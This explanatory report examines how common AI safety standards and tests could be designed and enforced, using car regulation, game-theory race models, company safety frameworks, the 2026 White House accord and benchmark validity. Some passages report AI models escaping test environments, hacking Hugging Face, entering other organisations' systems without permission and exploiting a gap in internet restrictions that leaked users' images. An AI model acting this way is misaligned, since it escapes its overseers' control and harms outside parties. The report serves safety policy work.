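# Common safety standards and tests for all AI developers: design and feasibility

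## What a common standard is, and what "the same for everyone" can mean

A common safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written specification that all developers of AI models, or all those in a defined group, must meet. Proposals for such a standard usually include tests, so that outsiders can check whether a developer has met it. Buyers of cars and household appliances have relied on such standards and tests for decades, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do.

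Pressure to change this grew during 2026. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organisations wrote to the US Senate to ask for compulsory independent audits and "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government rather than the companies. Several words in that request have technical meanings, and people who support it can still want different things.

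### The basic terms

A *standard* is a written, agreed specification of what a product or an organisation must do or achieve. HZN, Croatia's standards institute, gives the usual international definition, a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" and meant for common and repeated use. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, which is why the word "binding" matters in the Senate letter.

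A *test*, which AI researchers also call an evaluation, is a defined procedure that produces a result about a model. For example, a tester might send a chatbot a thousand dangerous requests and count the refusals. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A benchmark score does not show whether a model is safe enough. To judge that, someone has to choose a *pass mark*, the result that a model must reach to meet a standard or, on tests that measure dangerous abilities, must stay below.

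In an *audit*, outsiders examine whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification, which means confirming a specific claim (such as how much computing power went into training), and evaluation, which means any measurement or analysis of a model or the company behind it. The auditors they envision would read internal records and interview staff as well as test models.

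*Conformity assessment* is any procedure that shows compliance with a standard, from a developer's own declaration to a thorough outside inspection. *Certification* is a formal written statement of compliance, usually signed by an independent body but sometimes by the maker. A *licence* is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be illegal. A regulator can make a certificate a condition of a licence, but many certified products need no licence. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful AI models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of AI laws up to June 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

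A standards body writes down what a product must achieve, a tester measures the product against that requirement, an assessor attests to the result, and a legislature decides what happens to a developer that fails the test or never takes it. Without the last step, a developer is free to ignore the result.

### Process standards and performance standards

A process standard governs how an organisation works. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. According to the European Commission, it helps organisations set up an AI management system, meaning the responsibilities, records and reviews through which a company handles its AI. A company could follow the standard faithfully and still release a model that does badly on every safety test, because the standard sets no score that a model must reach.

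A performance standard governs what the product achieves. China has one for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025. It says that at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to breaches of privacy. An appendix of reference methods adds two pass marks: the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The second mark is needed because a model that refused every question would meet the first.

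The Chinese document also contains process clauses. For example, providers must assess the people who label their training data and have a mechanism for repeating safety assessments after important updates. Mixing performance and process requirements is probably unavoidable. A performance standard lets developers choose how to meet it, but it is only as good as the test behind it, and for many AI risks there is no generally trusted test. A process standard can do some good before such tests exist, but a company can produce the paperwork without making its systems safe. Brundage and colleagues have this danger in mind when they warn of auditing as a "checkbox exercise".

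### How car regulators divide the work

Car safety regulation already has all of these parts, though the United States and the European Union arrange them differently. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the federal standards. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) explains that, by law, a standard must be workable, meet a real safety need, and be written "in objective terms", so that a laboratory can measure whether a car complies. Manufacturers then certify their own vehicles, and the law requires them to take "reasonable care" in doing so. The agency does not approve vehicles before sale.

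The government checks cars afterwards. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency buys new cars from ordinary dealers and sends them to independent laboratories, which follow a step-by-step written procedure. Buying from dealers prevents makers from supplying specially prepared cars. If a car appears to fail, the agency opens an investigation, in which the maker may examine the car, review how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the laboratory's staff. If the evidence holds up, the agency presses for a recall. A maker that declines can face a formal finding of noncompliance after a public hearing, and civil penalties can reach $27,168 per violation.

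NHTSA's written test procedure governs the agency's own testing. The agency describes a federal standard as a minimum "threshold of performance", and a manufacturer can use other methods to satisfy itself that its car meets that threshold. Copying the laboratory's procedure does not guarantee compliance, because the procedure may be less demanding than the standard.

In the EU, a new model of car needs approval before it goes on sale. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an approval authority in a member state certifies that a type of vehicle, meaning a design together with its variants and versions, meets the requirements. The authority can designate a testing laboratory, called a technical service, to run the tests. For individual cars, the system relies largely on the manufacturer, which issues a certificate of conformity declaring that each one matches the approved type.

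Approval before sale did not stop cheating. In 2015 it emerged that some manufacturers had installed illegal "defeat devices", software that detected when a car was being tested and cut its emissions during the test. The Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* describes the rules adopted in response. Each EU country must now check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. At least a fifth of these checks must concern emissions, with verification under real driving conditions. The European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle. The EU kept approval before sale and moved towards the kind of after-sale testing that the US had run since 1968.

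### Four kinds of sameness

Someone who calls for the same standards for every AI developer may mean the same text, the same measurement, the same pass mark or the same consequence for failing. A regime can easily have one of these without the others.

The text of the rules is the easiest thing for legislators to make the same for everyone. CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing advanced AI, most of them US state bills, and found four duties in all of them: developers must adopt a safety framework, assess their models' risks, take measures to reduce those risks, and publish the framework. But a safety framework is the developer's own policy, and according to CSIS, developers decide whether and when a risk calls for mitigation.

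Suppose two companies under one such law both test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. One company gives its model 50 multiple-choice questions and starts to worry if it gets 80 per cent correct. The other asks novices to plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help, and starts to worry if they do better than novices with a search engine. Both companies have complied with the same provision, but readers can't tell from the published results which model is more dangerous, and each company has decided for itself what counts as too dangerous. The law may punish a company that has no framework, but it sets no common consequence for a bad result.

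The same measurement is harder to achieve. Every model must be asked the same questions under the same conditions, with the same effort to draw out what it can do. The Chinese standard sets a common pass mark but no common measurement, because it provides rules for building a bank of test questions rather than a shared bank. The Standardization Administration of China calls for at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so whoever builds the bank decides how to distribute the remaining 870 and, within broad limits, how hard to make all the questions.

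An assessor then draws at least 1,000 questions and requires 90 per cent of the answers to be acceptable. Chance has little effect with a sample of that size. For a model whose true rate is 90 per cent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or about one percentage point. The difficulty of the questions could shift the result much further, so a buyer could not tell which of two services is safer if both scored 92 per cent on their own question banks, even though both met the same pass mark.

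Many developers run the same public benchmarks under the same scoring rule, but none has to reach a particular score. Pass marks can also differ between developers by design. A requirement is uniform if it is identical for every developer it covers, and proportionate if it varies with the developer's size or the model's risk. Car law has both kinds. The European regulation has a separate category for vehicles produced in small series, and American law exempts approved makers of replica classic cars from the vehicle safety standards.

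An identical crash test with an identical limit would put different pressure on American and European carmakers, because the consequences of failing differ. An American car that fails a government test is already on the road, and its maker faces a recall, whereas a European design that fails at the approval stage never goes on sale. Consequences vary more in AI, because many standards carry none of their own. A catalogue entry classes China's standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, as "recommended". The standard gets its force from regulation. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reported that a 2024 forerunner supplied the criteria for a security assessment that Chinese regulations already required. The English translation's editors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, find it unclear how enforceable the stricter clauses are in such a competitive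 industry.

Using the same measurement probably deserves the most attention of the four. A common pass mark means little if developers reach it on tests of different difficulty, and adding a common penalty would favour the developer with the easiest test.

### Three models, three sets of difficulties

A closed chatbot is the case most like a car. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, so a regulator knows whom to address. Testers can examine the version that customers use, and after a failure the developer can change or withdraw every copy at once. All four kinds of sameness are achievable. The main difficulty is that the product keeps changing. An approved type of car stays much the same for years, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. A regulator would have to decide when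 an update is large enough to count as a new model and require a new test. It would also have to decide what to measure, since a chatbot consists of a model plus the filters around it. The Chinese standard applies its 90 per cent mark to what the model itself produces, before any other processing. Testing the finished product would give different results for the same system.

An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is easier to test in one respect, because any laboratory can test the same file without asking permission. Acting on the result is much harder, because the developer cannot recall copies on other people's computers the way a car maker can recall cars. Those people can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the original result then no longer describes the model they are using.

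It is unclear who should be responsible for such a copy. The Chinese standard places duties on whoever provides a service to the public, which would include a firm that builds a public chatbot on somebody else's downloaded model. It also requires providers to push security updates to models that run on a user's own device whenever the device is online. Those updates reach only copies that stay connected to an official channel, so they would miss a private copy on a disconnected machine. Brundage and colleagues limit their auditing scheme to closed models and consider only part of it relevant to open ones.

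The third case is a model that a company uses only on its own premises, perhaps to write code or to help develop its next model. Product law mostly doesn't cover things a company only uses itself, because its duties begin when a product goes on the market. The U.S. Code exempts vehicles that an established manufacturer puts on the road solely for testing and agrees not to sell. The European Union lets the maker of a test prototype choose whether to apply for approval of that individual vehicle. China's AI standard likewise covers only services "to the public".

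For cars this is reasonable, because a few prototypes driven by professionals can do only limited harm. The reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a developer's in-house model may be more capable than anything it sells. Brundage and colleagues note that developers might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, where tests of public products would miss them. The ARI letter complains that companies have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A common standard could cover these models if it applied to development or internal use instead of sale. Testers would then need access to confidential systems, and since there would be no sale to forbid, the consequence for failing would have to be a limit on how the company uses the model or continues to train it.

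### Where AI stands in December 2026

No test binds every AI developer. California, New York and Illinois have laws built around safety frameworks, and the EU has a code of practice under its AI Act, but CSIS finds that they differ in which developers, models and risks they cover. Six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Bipartisan talks on a Senate bill had stalled by then (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A federal role in testing was still only a proposal in October (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

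## The argument for binding every developer alike

Because no common test applies to them, AI developers decide for themselves how careful to be. Supporters of a common standard expect this to go wrong even if most developers mean well. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers' own safety rules differ.
2. Competition punishes a developer that is more careful than its rivals.
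3. One developer's failure harms people beyond its customers.
4. So a shared minimum, with penalties behind it, can do what voluntary caution cannot.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If the market rewarded the strictest developer, the others would copy its rules and no law would be necessary. If a careless developer hurt only its own customers, they could switch to another developer.

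### Twelve companies, twelve sets of rules

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve for SaferAI, a research organisation. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who inside the company is responsible. The researchers gave reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores.

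The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54 per cent, 20 points above the leader. Companies are strict about different things, so a common standard built only from what some company already promises would still demand more of every one of them.

Companies had the least to copy from one another in risk analysis, where the best practices of all twelve combined scored only 39 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. To address loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, most frameworks describe research plans instead of safeguards.

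The absolute scores deserve less weight than the differences between them. Stelling and colleagues compared a young field with industries that have managed risk for decades, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also graded written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the same twelve companies without grading them. The December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements and records which policies contain each. All twelve policies include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to full elicitation,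 which means trying to draw out the most a model can do. This gap matters because a company that doesn't look hard for a dangerous ability is more likely to miss it.

Policies that share an element can still define it differently. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. A new model that helps novices about as much as a rival's free model already does would probably cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Meta's. Cohere's entry in METR's list of risks includes malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, but not biological weapons.

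Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, such a law may reward companies for promising little.

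Both comparisons are a year old, and companies revise their frameworks often. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without any clear justification.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies agreed at the White House to a common text, known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with President Donald Trump, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

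It contains four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls should monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
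- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea came from a conversation at a state dinner the week before. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed. Both companies do have their own safety frameworks. Still, a text that competing companies must agree within days will tend towards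 whatever the least willing signatory can accept, and Zuckerberg himself described this one as "a start".

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement issued after the meeting. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The statement lists SpaceX where earlier reports listed xAI; both are Elon Musk's companies. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,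 points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Because the standards are "internal", each company can set its own, which limits what these deadlines can achieve. One company might require two senior engineers to approve any internet access for a model under test. Another might decide that keeping a log is enough. Both would have minimum standards in place on 31 January, and each would then hire its own auditor to check a different thing. The companies would have made the same commitment but would have no common measurement or pass mark. Their regular meetings, or a planned industry standards body, might produce common rules later.

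The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

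### What a careful company risks

A moral obligation might be enough if keeping the promise cost a company nothing. A simple game shows why supporters of binding rules doubt that it will be. Two firms compete for a market worth 10, and each must decide whether to spend 2 on safety. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one skips safety, it releases its product sooner and takes 8, leaving 2 for the careful firm. Each firm that skips safety also causes accidents, scandals and lawsuits that cost both firms 1.5 each. The table shows each firm's net payoff.

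| | B is careful | B skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1.5, B gets 6.5 |
| **A skips safety** | A gets 6.5, B gets −1.5 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets a payoff of 3 for being careful and 6.5 for skipping precautions. If B skips them, A gets −1.5 for being careful and 2 for skipping them too. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping precautions, and B is in the same position. So both skip them and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither firm is reckless or badly informed.

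In both cases, skipping brings the firm an extra 3.5, because it saves 2 on safety, gains 3 in market share, and loses 1.5 through the harm it does to itself. An expected penalty above 3.5 would therefore make being careful more profitable whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine slightly above 3.5 is enough if a regulator catches every offender, but if it catches only one in ten, the fine must exceed 35, which is more than three times the value of the whole market. If one unit stands for $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed $350 million even with certain detection, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

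The game also shows why supporters want the rule to bind everyone. If the penalty applies only to A, then A is careful and B skips, so A gets −1.5 instead of the 2 it would get with no rule. Harm falls because only one firm is causing accidents, but A now loses money by staying in business. If A leaves, the whole market goes to the firm without safeguards.

The game's result depends on the numbers used. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that a careful company can attract talent and customers and so push its rivals to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies, he writes, then became much more interested in the practice. In the game, if being the only careful firm *won* market share,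 and the gain was more than 0.5, safety would be the better choice even without a regulator. Amodei nevertheless calls the opposite pressure, a commercial race to the bottom, "very real", and he wants legislation as well.

Firms also face this choice more than once, which gives a voluntary agreement its best chance. Suppose each firm promises to be careful until the other skips, and to skip forever afterwards. A firm that cheats gets 6.5 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If *d* is the value a firm places on the next round relative to the present one, keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when 3 is at least 6.5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.78. Firms that believe the next few years will decide everything may not be that patient. They must also be able to see whether a rival has cheated, but under the September accord the auditors report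 to each company's own board.

*Racing to the Precipice*, an older paper that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, reaches a similar conclusion for a race that only one developer can win. Each team in its model has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster for everybody. The model also includes "enmity", how much a team minds losing to another. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

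Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one leads by 0.1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.1. With enmity *e*, the other team prefers this to losing whenever *s* is greater than 0.1/*e*. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader cannot choose a safety level above 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster at that level is 80 per cent. In this model, additional teams and greater enmity can increase the danger. Information about capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. Public test scores could therefore intensify a race if no minimum standard accompanied them.

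If the model includes a minimum safety level of 0.6, the leader can choose a level just under 0.7 without fear of being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30 per cent. The leader can be safer than the law requires because the law stops the other team from cutting safety far enough to overtake. These numbers are not estimates of the real risk, and in both models everyone either obeys the rule or is penalised for breaking it.

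### Do companies really behave this way?

OpenAI recently made much the same complaint about its own position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, released on 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that the world should "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and as people's own abilities improved. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one possible yardstick. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has left open where the threshold would lie and how a developer would pass.

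The company supports its case with its own experience. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. It argues that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. Reports differ on the date of the pause. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, places it in September, after a series of security incidents. But Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had already reported a pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment it was supposed to run in.

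OpenAI has an interest in emphasising how much the pause set it back. It was also short of computing power at the time, so a break in training may have set it back less than usual. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui also reports that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, as one would expect from a company that feared the consequences of stopping alone.

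Then again, OpenAI did stop alone, and so did Anthropic. In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Competition evidently doesn't rule out all voluntary caution, but these were short delays at two leading companies, and they are weak evidence of what either would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

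Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks call for measuring risks relative to competitors'. A company with such a policy can lower its standards because a rival has done so, and the rival can then do the same. There is also some evidence of haste. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives pressed for faster testing of a model, and that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI's models later hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

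OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability recognises that caution puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone, but 凤凰网 notes that the proposal contains no method of enforcement and no role for government. Without enforcement, companies that agreed to the limits would still gain by being the first to exceed them. The limits would also mainly hold back whichever company was ahead, whereas a minimum safety standard applies to the strongest and weakest developers alike.

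### Harm to people outside the bargain

In the game, careless firms hurt only themselves and each other. If the public suffers too, the case for a rule becomes stronger, because a firm has even less reason to consider all the harm it causes. Another company's model harmed Hugging Face, and OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models that were supposed to be undergoing evaluation entered other organisations' systems without permission. 凤凰网 describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Those users could not have protected themselves by choosing a more careful developer.

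The damage in these cases was limited enough for courts to order compensation, which suggests liability as an alternative to safety standards. In the game, a firm would no longer gain by skipping safety if the law made it pay for the harm it caused others and this raised its own loss from 1.5 to more than 5. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants robust liability as well as regulation because he sees the American public bearing the costs of the race. An advantage of liability is that it doesn't require anyone to agree on a test in advance.

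Liability works only after the harm, and only against a company that can pay. No company could compensate the victims of an epidemic that its model had helped someone start. The law is also unsettled. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. Liability and a common minimum can support each other, since a court may find it easier to judge a company's conduct against an agreed standard.

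When one AI developer fails, the others suffer too. The Straits Times cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. People who hold these views are unlikely to exempt the companies with the best safety frameworks.

### Objections

**A weak common rule can make things worse.** Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari make this case with a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The technology has two qualities, safety and performance, and both cost money to improve. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, with strict penalties. The general developer then builds the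 AI, the specialist improves it, and they split the revenue as they negotiated beforehand.

A weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no rule. The general developer knows that the specialist must meet the minimum, so it can spend less on safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist then does only what the law requires, which may be less than the two companies would have achieved without the rule. But when the regulator sets suitable standards for both, each can rely on the other to do its part, so safety and performance can both rise and both companies can be better off.

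This is a serious objection to some common rules, particularly those that leave out the companies that build AI models, but a much weaker objection to binding those companies. The model assumes strict penalties and a regulator that can measure safety, and neither assumption is safe for AI at present. It also describes two companies that work together, so it doesn't show how a weak rule would affect competitors. A weak rule could still do harm there if it gave a careless company an official certificate to show its customers.

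**A common rule can keep a bad test in use.** Legislators might require a test that researchers abandon a year later, and companies would still have to run it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, has said that technological progress has already "rendered obsolete" the AI principles in an earlier House report. SaferAI's scores suggest that this danger is greater in some areas than in others. The combined best practices of the twelve companies would score 75 per cent for governance, which includes who can stop a release and who checks the decision, but 39 per cent for risk analysis. A possible reason, according to Stelling and colleagues, is that companies can copy governance from older industries but must still invent much of their risk analysis. A legislature could fix the duties that are well understood and require regular revision of the tests. That would reduce the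 problem but not remove it, because a regulator may be slow to give up a test that companies have spent years learning to pass.

If every developer uses the same safeguards, nobody learns whether another kind would have worked better. A blind spot in a shared test would also affect every model at once. With twelve frameworks, researchers can at least see what each company has tried. Stelling and colleagues themselves argue that when one company adopts a measure, others can no longer easily dismiss it as impractical.

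A minimum leaves companies free to experiment above it, so the objection applies mainly to rules that dictate methods in detail. It's also unclear how much anyone learns from the present variety. When two companies measure different things against different baselines, their results don't show whose safeguards are better. Some common measurement would probably make their differences more informative. The worry about shared blind spots is harder to answer, and is a good reason to let developers and outside testers add their own tests.

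**The risks may not justify rules at all.** Trump opposes federal legislation and trusts the companies to police themselves. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said after signing the accord that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". His claim doesn't deny that AI is risky, but if true it would undermine the second premise, because a company that loses nothing by being careful needs no protection from careless rivals.

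He may well be right about some measures. Customers want models that don't leak their data, so a company that prevents leaks can sell more. The argument is difficult to extend to measures that take time, since two of his fellow signatories have delayed training for safety and one says this hurt its competitive position. And if safety really didn't disadvantage companies, a common minimum would be a small burden on all but the careless ones.

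## What can be tested, and what makes results comparable

Enforcing a common minimum standard requires a way to test for it. To judge whether a model could contribute to a particular harm, testers must describe how the harm could happen, decide which of the model's abilities would make it easier, and choose tasks that represent that ability. They then get the model to perform as well as it can, score the results, account for chance, and compare the score with a pass mark. Two developers who make different choices at any of these steps can reach different verdicts on equally dangerous models.

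Help with a cyberattack is a useful example to follow through the steps. It is one of the easier dangers to test, because a computer can check automatically whether a break-in worked.

### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

A threat scenario describes who does what to whom. Suppose a criminal with little training uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records for ransom. Skilled gangs can do this without AI, so what matters is how much the model adds. The criminal might need help finding a weakness in the network, getting in through it, or moving from one machine to the next. If free software already finds the weaknesses and most amateurs get stuck once they are inside, a test of whether the model can find weaknesses measures the wrong ability.

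Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital's network, so they need substitutes. The cheapest is a multiple-choice exam on computer security. A more realistic one is a set of practice networks, each with a hidden file that the model can read only after breaking in.

The most direct test compares how well people do with and without a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. The same design would work for cyberattacks, but it needs a lot of novices. If 4 out of 40 succeed without the model and 10 out of 40 succeed with it, the model seems to add 15 percentage points. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the model might not help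 at all or might help a great deal.

Practice networks are cheaper, but they may lack staff watching for intruders and the strange old equipment that real hospitals have. Researchers use the term *construct validity* for how well a score supports a claim about what people care about.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of published benchmarks, meaning how well they measure what they claim to measure. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these papers, 78 per cent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common in alignment benchmarks, which often target vague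 qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

Benchmark makers also often use whatever material is easy to get. Such material was the only source of tasks for 12 per cent of the benchmarks and a partial source for another 27 per cent. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with large numbers. A cyber test that borrowed puzzles from student hacking contests could have the same problem, because the organisers make sure that every puzzle has a solution.

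When two experts read the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out the private tests that companies and governments run, which could be better or worse than those in the conference papers it covers.

Even a good set of tasks stops distinguishing between models once their scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answers in advance can't score much above 93 per cent. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 95 per cent, only models that had seen the answers could have passed.

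### What two developers have to hold constant

Even if developers A and B use the same 500 practice networks, their scores may not be comparable, because a score also depends on elicitation and grading. The table lists what has to match.

| Condition | A mismatch that would spoil the comparison |
|---|---|
| Model version | A tests an early version, B the one that customers will use |
| Unseen tasks | B's model met some of the networks, with solutions, during training |
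| Tools | A's model can run programs, B's can only write text |
| Computing budget | A's model may reason for ten minutes per network, B's for two hours |
| Attempts | A's model gets one try, B's gets ten |
| Safeguards | A leaves refusals and filters on, B turns them off |
| Grader | A counts only complete break-ins, B gives partial credit |

Safeguards need particular care because testers need to measure both what a model can do and how well its protections stop people from using that ability. A model that refuses every request scores zero on the practice networks, but that score is little guide to what a criminal could do after getting around the refusals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the guardrails on a released product can hide the model's true abilities. Limits on the number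 of queries can also leave testers with too few trials for a statistically significant result. The researchers recommend testing versions that don't refuse, and reading the model's written reasoning to tell a refusal from a real failure. A common standard would probably need separate scores with the safeguards off and on.

Elicitation also takes time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Testers who had a month with another model would have more chances to fix broken tools and try better instructions, which might make that model look more dangerous.

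Some of the clearest measurements of these effects come from a benchmark unrelated to danger. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, which requires all 16 answers to be correct.

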